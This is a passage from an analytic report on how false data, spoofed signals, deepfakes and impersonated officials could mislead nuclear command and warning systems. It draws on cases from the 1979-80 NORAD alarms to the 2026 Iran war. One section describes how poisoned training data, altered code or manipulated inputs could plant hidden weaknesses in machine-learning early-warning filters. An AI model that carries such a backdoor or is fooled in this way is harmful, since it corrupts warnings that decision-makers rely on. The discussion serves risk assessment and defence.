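| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles | The duty officer opened a missile display conference |
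| Soon after | Pentagon: 220 land-based missiles, all shown as having landed | Officers upgraded the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | | The conference ended, and SAC ended its alert a minute later |

Officers had good reasons to doubt the computer's missile count from the beginning. The boards that showed the count also showed indications from the sensors, and those were blank. By the time the Pentagon's display listed 220 missiles as landed, nobody had reported an explosion.

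NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed a false missile, so its commanders could not see what their computers were sending to everyone else. SAC and the Pentagon had to tell them by telephone.

The simulated attack of November 1979 did not have the random numbers of the June 1980 false alarm, but sensors that showed no attack exposed both. A forger who put consistent numbers into NORAD's computers would therefore still have had to falsify the data that the sensors sent directly to the other command posts.

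Forces could move in response to false data even if no one believed it. SAC started engines as a precaution even when it knew the data was ambiguous, because bombers might not escape if it waited for certainty. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically prompted the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft left after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, and the National Security Archive reports that it stayed up for several hours. In Washington, the president's emergency aircraft taxied into take-off position before an officer told the crew to hold, according to a White House fact sheet in the National Security Archive.

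Another country's sensors can detect aircraft that move in response to a false warning. Reporters in 1980 asked whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert and start a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's. The Soviet officers would have no false data to find, because the aircraft on their screens would be real.

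On 6 June NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and SAC crews started their engines again. A software change meant to catch the error did not catch it immediately. GAO lists the incident among the threat assessment conferences, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, says the response did not reach that level, and Hart and Goldwater's count matches this account.

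Investigators traced the fault to an integrated circuit that cost 46 cents. Four laboratories and companies examined tarnish on its pins and ruled that out as the cause. Brown later told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. This was almost certainly a machine error, though people had designed the message format that made it so dangerous. Specialists took weeks to reach that conclusion, and even then they were not completely certain. A crew on watch could tell that the data was wrong but could not tell whether it came from a fault or had been forged.

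The best-known story about these alerts may belong to June 1980 rather than November 1979. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, while the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, and so does the figure of 2,200, which contains only the zeros and twos that the faulty circuit produced. The figure of 250 does not fit that fault, and Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November. He may have merged the two incidents.

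GAO lists five threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, none of which involved an enemy forging a warning. This is useful evidence about the United States in those two years, but we can infer little from it about later decades or other nuclear states, whose records are mostly closed.

### When the sensor is wrong

Direct sensor reports don't help if the sensor is the source of the error. In October 1960, an American early warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack, which officers quickly recognised as false. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, and an echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. By then the radar may have sent more pulses, and equipment that matches the echo to a later pulse will place the object far too close. The radar had detected a real object but the system processed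 the signal incorrectly, so this was a machine error, like the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which was probably caused by sunlit clouds.

The Mount Hebo radar error of 3 October 1979 is the best-documented example of how officers respond to false warning data. In a memo to Brzezinski that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) describes being connected to a conference call at four in the morning. One of three radars on the west coast had reported, "with high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules required the duty officer to start a more urgent call with Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

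Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The phrase "high confidence" is easy to misunderstand, because a radar in perfect working order can still mistake a falling rocket body for a missile. High confidence that the equipment is working is a good reason for officers to take a report seriously, but it does not measure how often working equipment makes this mistake.

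### False ships and false positions

Deliberate false signals are well documented in ship tracking. Large merchant ships must broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps ships avoid collisions. Warships can also use it. Websites collect the messages and plot the ships' tracks on public maps, although an ordinary AIS message contains nothing that proves who sent it.

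In June 2021, Automatic Identification System (AIS) data falsely showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported at the time that webcams in Odesa showed both ships still in port. The deception was deliberate, though nobody has publicly proved who was responsible. Bjorn Bergman, who studied AIS data for the environmental group SkyTruth, later identified false tracks for nearly 100 warships. He found patterns in the false messages that genuine ones lacked, and the satellite images he checked showed open water at the reported positions.

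A warship's crew would be hard to fool this way, because its own radar and lookouts would find nothing at the false position. Politicians, journalists and analysts ashore are easier targets. Days after the false track appeared, HMS Defender actually sailed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said it had fired warning shots, which Britain denied. Anyone who had believed the earlier track would have taken this for a second provocation in a week.

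Interference with satellite navigation can make a ship broadcast a false position without any deceit by its crew. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. Jamming drowns these out, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. A jammed receiver usually loses its position, which warns the crew, but a spoofed one can go on displaying a plausible but false position.

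Interference with satellite navigation affected many ships in the Gulf during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Two oil tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, collided near the Strait of Hormuz on 17 June, but the United Arab Emirates attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement. Claims of interference can also be doubtful. On 1 September 2025 the European Commission said that its president's aircraft had lost satellite navigation the day before while approaching Plovdiv in Bulgaria, and that the Bulgarian authorities suspected Russia. The tracking service Flightradar24 replied that the aircraft had reported good navigation signals throughout the flight.

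### Machine learning between the sensor and the screen

Machine learning software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* reports that simple forms of AI already operate in American early warning sensors. According to the paper, more advanced forms could process large volumes of satellite, radar and other data, which would give decision-makers more time.

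Hart and Goldwater explained that the infrared satellites must be sensitive enough to catch every launch, but not so sensitive that they overwhelm crews with irrelevant detections. A fixed brightness threshold handles this badly. A trained model could weigh brightness together with movement, location, weather and the angle of the sun, and might distinguish sunlight on high clouds from a launch. A filter that removed 99% of the 147 conferences on possible threats in 1979 and early 1980 would have left one or two.

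Developers have thousands of real examples of false alarms but none of a nuclear attack. They have real recordings of rockets from missile tests, space launches and conventional wars, but their examples of a mass nuclear attack have to come from simulations.

A simulated attack reflects its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would behave. If they assume hundreds of missiles, a model trained on the simulation may treat five as harmless, as Petrov was inclined to do. The simulation software also leaves accidental traces in the data, such as noise that is too regular. If every attack in the training data is simulated and every false alarm is real, a model can score very well by learning to tell simulations from recordings. It might then miss a real attack, which would lack those traces. If it had been running on 9 November 1979, it would probably have classified the test scenario as an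 attack with great confidence, because it had learned to detect simulated attacks.

Good test results would not reveal this fault if the test attacks were simulated too. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a filter correctly flags 99% of simulated attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. Its apparent likelihood ratio is 99 when it flags an event. When it dismisses one, the ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.99, so officers would divide the odds of attack by 99. If the filter would flag only 60% of real attacks, the ratios change very unequally:

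| Filter's output | Apparent effect on the odds of attack | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the event | Multiplies them by 99 | Multiplies them by 60 |
| Dismisses the event | Divides them by 99 | Divides them by about 2.5 |

An alarm from this filter would be nearly as informative as officers believed, but an all-clear would be almost worthless. Officers could not learn this from experience, because they would have faced no real attacks.

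Unfamiliar inputs cause a related failure. A simple classifier trained to sort events into missiles, satellites and aircraft must put every event into one of those categories, even if the event belongs in none of them. If its training data included no echoes from the moon, it would assign such an echo to whichever category fitted best, possibly with a high confidence score. The score measures how well the input fits patterns in the training data and may differ from the actual chance that the classification is correct. Developers can add a category for unknown events, but crews would then have to investigate those events in the same few minutes.

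An enemy could also create the unfamiliar input on purpose. The Federation of American Scientists warns that poisoned training data or altered code can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and that manipulated inputs could distort early warning analysis once the model is in use. Unlike a false radio signal, which has to resemble a real one closely enough for the receiver and its operators to accept it, a manipulated input only has to make the model put it in the wrong category, and a person looking at the same data might notice nothing odd. Such tampering is harder to find in large models because they are opaque. The federation therefore recommends simulated attacks on both the software and its operators, and trials with people who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

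Where the software sits in the system matters as much as its accuracy. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised the false data because they could see sensor reports that had not passed through the faulty computer. If one model filtered the satellite and radar data before anyone saw them, its mistakes could appear on every screen, and a blank sensor panel might mean only that the model had removed real missiles from the data.

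## Fake images, video and news in a crisis

Someone who cannot break into a warning computer can still post a fake video, which the officers, ministers and presidents who judge warnings can see on their phones. False accusations about weapons of mass destruction long predate generative AI. CSIS's *Nuclear Mis- and Disinformation and Impacts to the American Public* describes how the Soviet Union, China and North Korea spread the story from 1951 to 1953 that the United States was using biological weapons in Korea. Such a campaign once needed a state behind it. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, argues that large language models require far less expertise than earlier tools, so many more people could attempt one. The opening of his article appears on Stanford FSI's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*.

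### From a post to a commander

Someone posts a clip, and other accounts repost it until a news outlet picks it up. An open-source intelligence analyst may then collect it, and an intelligence staff may mention it in a commander's briefing. Everyone on this route has a chance to check the clip. On a shorter route, the leader sees it on a phone or television before any staff officer has looked at it.

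The early steps are well documented. According to The Cipher Brief, the European Digital Media Observatory called the June 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran "The First AI War" because generative AI produced more of the misinformation about it than older methods did. The three most-viewed fake videos together drew over 100 million views. Hackers can also skip these steps, as when an Iranian group known as Cotton Sandstorm took over streaming services in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada and ran a newscast with an AI-generated presenter.

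People can act quickly on fake images, even in peacetime. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread through accounts with paid verification marks. An Indian television channel reported the explosion, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes before the local fire department denied that it had happened.

| Step | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Post and amplification | Observed many times | Fakes of the 2025 and 2026 wars involving Iran |
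| News coverage | Observed | Indian outlets reported a fake Pakistani admission in May 2025 |
| A government's analysts believe a public fake | Conjecture | Fact-checkers examine fakes daily, but no public case shows a warning staff misled by one |
| Commander's briefing presents it as true | Conjecture | None public |
| Leader sees it directly | Observed, by the leader's own account | President Trump and the burning aircraft carrier, 2026 |
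| Minister answers it with a nuclear threat | Observed once | Pakistan, 2016 |
| Forces move, or a leader orders a launch | Conjecture | None public |

Lin is more confident about the middle of this table. In passages that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted as *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment might lead to an increased risk* (2026), he writes that synthetic content shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, often with more impact than traditional intelligence. None of the documented cases shows a fake outweighing secret intelligence in a briefing, so that part of his argument is better treated as a forecast.

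### A surrender, a mobilisation and two lost aircraft

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24. They posted a video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and ran a surrender message across the channel's live ticker. The head fitted the body badly and the voice was too deep. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky posted a genuine video the same day to deny it. Meta removed copies from its platforms. There is no record of any Ukrainian unit surrendering because of the video.

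Ukraine was well placed to expose this fake because Zelensky was alive, had a working connection and was already addressing the country by video every day, so viewers had plenty of real footage to compare it with. A leader who had lost communications could not have issued a denial, and people might have taken the silence as confirmation.

On 5 June 2023, hackers broadcast a forged emergency address by Vladimir Putin on radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine. The fake Putin said that Ukrainian troops had invaded, imposed martial law in three border regions and announced a general mobilisation. The story was somewhat plausible because armed groups had raided the Belgorod region from Ukraine in the preceding weeks. The Bulgarian outlet Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* ("How could fake videos lead to the end of the world?") summarises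 a *Foreign Affairs* article by Erin Dumbacher, who says that the broadcast convinced people. Within hours, the Kremlin's spokesman denied that the address was genuine, and there is no sign that any foreign government treated it as real.

For a foreign analyst, this was a more dangerous fake than the surrender video, because mobilisation by a nuclear state makes any alarm that follows more likely to be real. A Kremlin denial is weaker evidence than Zelensky's was, because a government secretly preparing an attack would also issue one. The analyst would need other evidence, such as whether recruitment offices were calling anyone up.

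The third fake was more successful at deceiving journalists. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a video appeared to show Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, admitting that Pakistan had lost two fighter aircraft. A forger had put new words to footage of an earlier press conference. Several Indian outlets reported the admission, and the clip drew hundreds of thousands of views before X users attached a warning. Fact-checkers soon exposed it, and no commander on either side is known to have acted on it.

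All three cases were deliberate deception, and the clip of Chaudhry was part of a longer series of fakes. Deepfake Watch's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era*, by journalists at the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM, describes a coordinated campaign against India that has run since the May conflict. In one video, released hours after an Indian fighter crashed at the Dubai Air Show, the head of the Indian Air Force appeared to criticise his government for buying the aircraft. A Pakistani planner who believed it would have underestimated the unity of India's command.

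The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* lists AI-driven disinformation first among three ways AI could start an unintended war, and begins with the hours after Indian strikes on 10 May 2025. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) warns that a single well-timed fake could push India or Pakistan to the point of no return. The May 2025 conflict provides little support for this warning. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (2026), Indian and Pakistani analysts concluded that neither side made a nuclear threat or thought the other had made one, although President Trump said afterwards that he had stopped a nuclear conflict.

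### Officials who believed the news

The clearest case of an official acting on a fake involved no AI. In December 2016 the website AWD News published an invented story that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story named the minister as Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the post seven months earlier. Three days after the story appeared, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The next day Israel's defence ministry said publicly that the reported statement was fictitious.

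Somebody made the story up deliberately, though perhaps only to attract readers, and Asif believed it. He sat on the National Command Authority, the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but he could not have ordered their use alone. The exchange had no known effect on either country's forces, but it shows that a text-only fake, which anyone could have disproved with one search, can lead a member of a nuclear command body to make a nuclear threat.

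In May 2025 a second Pakistani official made a similar mistake with smaller consequences. Ishaq Dar, the foreign minister and deputy prime minister, told the Senate that a *Daily Telegraph* headline had called Pakistan's air force the king of the skies. The headline came from a fake front page that had spread online, and the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* exposed it. Dar's ministry had staff who could have checked the quotation, but either nobody did or nobody told him it was fake.

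A government can also produce the false story itself. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) introduces an article by Polina Sinovets on Russia's October 2022 campaign alleging that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Sinovets argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance and to protect the withdrawal of 20,000 to 30,000 troops from Kherson. One photograph that Russia's foreign ministry published as evidence came from a Slovenian agency for radioactive waste.

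Officials did act on this allegation, though not in the way Moscow might have hoped. Russia's defence minister telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to make it. The American, British and French governments jointly rejected it, and Ukraine invited international inspectors, who found no sign of such work at the sites Russia had named. Although the story was false, the danger of nuclear use may have been real. According to the Carnegie Endowment's paper, both public and secret evidence from late September to early October 2022 indicated that Russian military leaders were setting the stage for a possible nuclear detonation.

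### The war with Iran

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, posts on X claimed to show the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln damaged by an Iranian strike. PolitiFact (2026) rated the claim false, and other fact-checkers traced one of the clips to an old video game. PolitiFact (2026) also reported that the lines of the ship in another video did not match press photographs of the real carrier. Some of these posts may have been honest mistakes, but whoever relabelled the game footage deceived people. The same day, a real Iranian drone attack killed six American service members in Kuwait.

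Two weeks later, President Trump described seeing footage that appeared to show the ship burning. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks During a Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) records that he spoke at the White House on 16 March. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026), he said he had telephoned a general to ask why the Lincoln seemed to be burning, and the general told him that nobody had fired a bullet at it. Trump called this his first glimpse of AI. He did not say where he had seen the footage or on which day he made the call. Iran's general staff had claimed two days before the speech that its forces had "neutralized" the carrier, so he might have been checking that claim as well.

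His account, if accurate, is the best public evidence that a wartime fake can reach an American president. It also describes a successful check. Trump doubted what he saw, or at least asked about it, and the general could get the answer from people on the ship. Nothing suggests that Trump ordered anything before the call.

Fabricated satellite images could do more damage than fake combat video, because analysts use genuine satellite images to check other claims. CBS, for example, used them to show that Iran had struck at least 31 American military and diplomatic sites in eight countries, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump's AI-Generated Video of Praying Troops Called 'Absolutely Sickening'* (2026).

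The best-known fakes of this kind predate current software. In July 2014, after a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers nearby. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with commercial images of the same ground and concluded ten months later that the ministry had misdated and altered them. If a forger had also controlled the commercial images, or if clouds had covered the area that week, outsiders would have had much less evidence for checking the ministry's claim.

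### Genuine footage that people dismiss

Trump checked the carrier story successfully but judged other reports less well. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that on 15 March he accused Iran of using AI to mislead the public in three cases, including its "kamikaze boats", which he said do not exist. The Thai newspaper Thairath adds that Reuters had found footage from the Iraqi port of Basra in which an Iranian boat packed with explosives struck an oil tanker and killed people. Trump also said that pictures of burning buildings in Tel Aviv, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were "all AI", although Iran was firing missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states. The CBS count does not directly test that remark, since it covers only American sites and a much longer period. The claim about the boats is therefore the firmer example of a leader rejecting something real.

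A president who believes that the enemy fakes its successes may discount a true report of an enemy success. He may also weaken the people who could correct him. Trump accused Western news organisations, without giving evidence, of coordinating with Iran to spread AI-made stories. The day before, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission had threatened the licences of broadcasters that did not "correct course" in covering the war.

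People can also treat their suspicion that a video is AI-generated as evidence that its subject is dead. In March 2026, posts said that an AI video of Benjamin Netanyahu proved the Israeli prime minister was dead, a claim that Loreben Tuquero of PolitiFact rated false. During Sudan's civil war, when the paramilitary commander known as Hemedti was rumoured to have died, people dismissed footage of him as a deepfake. A leader can normally disprove such a rumour by appearing on camera, but this does not work if the audience thinks any video could be synthetic. An adversary or a subordinate might then act on the belief that nobody is in command.

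*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examined how Sudanese audiences reacted to two recordings. The first was a genuine conversation, leaked in 2023, in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and others expressed unpopular views about the 2018 revolution. Ardol replied on X that AI had produced it. Mohamed coded 105 of the most-liked comments under his reply and found that 91.4% distrusted the post, while 1.9% believed him. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet have produced the inside jokes and overlapping voices. The second was a cloned voice of General al-Burhan, the head of the army, apparently ordering attacks on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1% distrusted the post and 9.4% trusted it.

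The audience appeared to be right both times, but its reasons are less encouraging. Only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed recorded for distrusting the fake concerned AI, while 37% concerned distrust of the person who posted it. Some commenters accepted the false recording as real and defended what the general seemed to say. Commenters were judging the speaker, and they might have believed a fake from a source they liked. Mohamed cautions that comments are a poor guide to beliefs, and a sample of the most-liked comments favours popular opinions.

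Ardol failed to gain a liar's dividend, the benefit a liar gets from dismissing true evidence as fake. American experiments suggest that such denials work better against text than against video. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues reported in 2024, from survey experiments with more than 15,000 adults, that politicians who called a true scandal misinformation gained support when people had read about it, but generally not when they had watched video of it. Video may become easier to deny as people learn how easily software can fake it.

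In the earlier invented example, genuine launch footage appears in 60% of real attacks. If forgers publish equally convincing footage in 60% of false alarms, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and by Bayes' rule the footage should not change an analyst's estimate of the probability of an attack. Forgers can achieve this by publishing enough such clips, without persuading anyone that a particular clip is real.

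### Lin's three scenarios

Lin offers three hypothetical cases in which AI contributes to nuclear escalation. Drollette says they show AI shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence and destabilising the signals that nuclear states send each other about their intentions. A newsletter reprinted as CND Salisbury's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 23rd 2026* (2026) gives the settings as Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe. Leaders in these settings would have very different amounts of time and different means to check a fake.

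A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would need weeks of visible preparation. The United States has its own satellites, and commercial companies photograph Chinese ports regularly, so a great deal of evidence would contradict a fake video of troops boarding ships. A fake would be more likely to be believed once fighting had started. Footage of a sinking American carrier could put a president under pressure to retaliate, and a telephone call like the one that worked in March 2026 might not work if the ship was keeping radio silence or jamming had cut its links. Even then, the likely result is a faster conventional war. The footage would not make anyone in Washington think that missiles were heading for the United States.

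North Korea has fewer ways to check such reports. It has no early warning satellites, so foreign news and social media probably make up a larger share of what its leaders know. A law it passed in 2022 allows nuclear use if an attack on the leadership appears imminent, and calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. A false report that the United States was evacuating its civilians from South Korea could look like preparation for such an attack. In September 2017, American military families in South Korea received fake evacuation orders by text message and social media, and the American command there denied them the same day. North Korea is not known to have reacted. Of the three settings, this one has the weakest filters against false reports, but outsiders know very little about what Kim Jong Un reads or whom he asks.

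During a NATO exercise, Russian satellites and radars would detect real aircraft and convoys, so a fake would only have to change what Russian officers thought those movements were for. According to Yesin, Soviet missile regiments deployed to the field in response to the November 1983 exercise without any forged evidence. More recently, Russia's dirty-bomb campaign coincided with NATO's annual nuclear exercise and Russia's own, and neither side mistook the other's exercise for an attack. Washington said Moscow had notified it of the Russian exercise in advance. A forger would have had to overcome that notice as well as the sensor evidence.

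Any of these crises would still seem to need a false alarm from the sensors before it led to a launch on warning, and no public video can cause one. But a false alarm could happen by chance while the fakes were being believed. Suppose that a series of fakes keeps officers at the crisis base rate for two weeks, and that the alarm sounds falsely in 1 of every 10,000 half-hours, as in the earlier example. The chance of at least one false alarm in those 672 half-hours is about 6.5%. Officers who believed the crisis was real would give that alarm a 90% chance of being an attack. If the fakes were the only reason for the crisis, the right figure would be 0.9%. Other checks might still reveal the error, as they did in 1979 and 1980.

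### Do institutions catch fakes in time?

An obvious objection is that governments do not base decisions on social media. Intelligence agencies have satellites, intercepted messages and agents that a public fake does not affect, and they can contact a ship to check a report that it is on fire. The two best-known deepfakes of the war in Ukraine failed within a day. Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024, and according to a Carnegie Endowment publication, most were frightening talk with no change in the forces' readiness. A government that monitored those forces could distinguish one dangerous month from years of rhetoric. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, also prefers institutional safeguards against deepfakes to digital ones, but he writes of improving the institutional ones, which implies that they currently fall short.

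This argument is good for staffs but weaker for the leaders they serve. Asif answered the false Israeli threat himself, Dar quoted the false headline himself, and by Trump's account the fake burning carrier reached him before the general's answer did. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, although it names no cases. The article is otherwise sceptical of alarm about AI and nuclear weapons, and predicts that no government will let a machine decide on their use. Dumbacher worries that Trump views deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. In November 2026 Trump shared an AI-generated video of praying troops that had carried a label on TikTok, but the label was not visible on his post.

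Institutions also pass fakes on. Sudan's national television broadcast an AI-generated recording of Hemedti after its origin was public. American intelligence reports in 2002 drew on forged letters about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The CIA had the uranium claim removed from a speech that October, but President Bush told Congress in January 2003 that Britain had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. British officials said they had other evidence for the claim. International inspectors declared the letters forgeries in March, less than two weeks before the invasion.

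Lin worries that plausible false leads will flood analysts who must treat each one as potentially meaningful. If a watch centre received 600 clips an hour and each took ten minutes to check, every hour would bring 100 hours of work. The staff would have to choose which clips to check, and a genuine one might wait in the queue. Software that detects fakes could shorten the queue if it is accurate enough.

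The record of successes is also biased because it includes only fakes that somebody exposed, so it would miss one that misled an intelligence service and stayed secret. None of the known fakes arrived together with a missile alarm. Zelensky answered the false surrender the same day, which was fast enough for an army in the field but would be far too slow for a president judging a missile alarm. AI Frontiers adds that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came from its frantic early days. President Kennedy had nearly two weeks to drop them.

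## Impersonated leaders and forged orders

A forged call, voice message or written order goes to one person or one unit, so there may be nobody else to notice that something is wrong, whereas thousands of strangers see a public fake and some of them check it. The forger also chooses when to send the message, and the best time is a crisis, when the recipient already expects bad news.

### The call to Pakistan's president

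On 26 November 2008, gunmen from a Pakistan-based group began attacking Mumbai. Late on 28 November, while the attack continued, a man telephoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and introduced himself as Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported a week later that the caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory words and threatened military action unless Pakistan moved against the people behind the attack.

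The prime minister hurried back to Islamabad. The air force went to its highest alert for about a day and flew patrols with live ammunition. Security officials told reporters that tens of thousands of troops might move from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Dawn relied on unnamed sources, but a diplomat who knew about the calls told Reuters that the report was true. Dawn described no change in Pakistan's nuclear forces.

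Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, telephoned the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night. He told her that he had spoken only to Pakistan's foreign minister and that the conversation had been cordial. The minister confirmed this publicly.

Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, nevertheless insisted that the call was genuine. According to Dawn (2008), she said that officials had processed, verified and cross-checked it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) quotes her as saying that it came from "a verified official phone number" of the Indian foreign ministry. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, which draws on leaked American cables, reports that an Indian official told American diplomats that Mukherjee had made the call, then retracted this two days later. The American ambassador concluded that Mukherjee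 had not telephoned, and suspected that the official had seen notes prepared in case Zardari rang.

The call was almost certainly a deliberate deception, but it is less clear who made it. Some officials in Islamabad blamed somebody inside the Indian ministry because the caller ID showed a Delhi number, while India hinted that the caller had manipulated the ID. A year later Dawn reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison for the killing of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, and that he had used a mobile phone in his cell.

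The hoax worked without AI, and perhaps without a good imitation of Mukherjee's voice. By India's account, Mukherjee had never spoken to Zardari by telephone and had last met him informally in May, so Zardari would have had little memory of how Mukherjee sounded.

A caller using Mukherjee's name also tried to reach Rice, but American checks stopped him. Pakistan had checks too, which required staff to write down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry, involve the Indian mission and then call back. An official admitted to Dawn that staff had skipped all of these steps and put the call straight through because of the tension over Mumbai. Calling back a number the caller supplies proves little if the forger controls it. The ministry and the mission were stronger checks because the hoaxer could not choose who answered there.

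### Orders to families and troops

On 21 September 2017, two days after President Trump threatened at the United Nations to "totally destroy" North Korea, some American military families in South Korea received false evacuation orders by text message and Facebook. A spokesman told Stars and Stripes (2017) that "a handful" of service members and relatives had reported the orders, though nobody knew how many people had received them. Many people said the message vanished when they unlocked their phones.

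News of the fake evacuation order reached commanders within an hour, and a spokesman knew of nobody who had acted on it. The families had practised for evacuations and could ask their unit's evacuation representative whether the order was real. The sender deliberately deceived people with plain text, which required no AI. The command warned people not to open links in the messages, so the sender may have wanted to collect their data more than to make them leave. The US military opened an investigation, according to *U.S. army probes fake evacuation orders* (Yang, 2017), but nobody has publicly identified the sender.

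Hayes (2018) notes in *US FORCES KOREA* the concern that North Korea might have taken the hoax as a sign that an attack was coming. If hundreds of families had gone to the airport, the hoax would have caused real departures, just as a faulty chip caused real aircraft movements in 1980.

The most lethal reported case came in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran. ProPublica reports that Israeli cyber specialists sent Iran's top military leaders a fake message summoning them to a bunker, which Israel then destroyed. The JC (2025) instead describes a fake telephone call to 20 senior air force officers, citing an Israeli commentator and unnamed Israeli sources. The commentator added that the strike left nobody to order a first salvo of 1,000 missiles. Ynet's *'We knew they would meet'* gives the Israeli military's public version, that its intelligence discovered the officers meeting to plan an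 attack. These accounts may be compatible, but the anonymous Israeli sources should be treated with some caution, because Israel gains if Iranian officers distrust every summons. None of the accounts establishes that AI played a part.

Claims from 2026 are weaker still. In February the Russian state agency RIA Novosti quoted a soldier who said that his unit had captured a Ukrainian platoon commander and used the man's phone to pose as him. By this account, the Russians persuaded Ukrainian units to drop supplies on positions that Russia already held. When the commander's superiors asked for a photograph, the Russians used AI to make him look wounded. The deception ended when the Ukrainians contacted his relatives and asked personal questions that the Russians could not answer from the phone.

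A month earlier another state agency, TASS, quoted Russian security officials as saying that fake accounts in commanders' names were sending threats to Russian units. Both stories come from one side in a war, and neither has independent confirmation.

Forgers can reach individual soldiers. News Ghana's *Iran-Linked Hackers Threaten US Troops, Claim to Have Leaked Marines' Personal Data* (2026) reports that a hacker group linked to Iran sent WhatsApp threats to American service members in Bahrain in April 2026. The hackers did not impersonate a commander, but their messages appeared to come from a Bahraini number belonging to a legitimate business, and a forged order could have been sent the same way.

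### Familiar faces on a video call

Video impersonation also began without AI. In March 2022 someone posing as Ukraine's prime minister spoke to the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, who became suspicious and ended the call. South China Morning Post's *Russia calling?* (2023) reports that the security company Proofpoint attributed the call to Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, Russian pranksters known as Vovan and Lexus. Proofpoint found that the pair had used "extensive makeup" in some calls.

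In September 2024 someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had left office as Ukraine's foreign minister earlier that month, arranged a video call with Senator Ben Cardin, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Aides told Stars and Stripes (2024) that the face and voice matched Kuleba's, and officials thought the impostor had probably used AI. Cardin became suspicious when the caller asked about the coming American election. The caller also demanded to know whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, according to a Senate security notice quoted in Dark Reading's *Elaborate Deepfake Operation Takes a Meeting With US Senator*. Cardin's staff ended the call and checked with the State Department, which confirmed that the man was not Kuleba. An impostor who asked only what the real Kuleba might have asked could have kept the senator talking.

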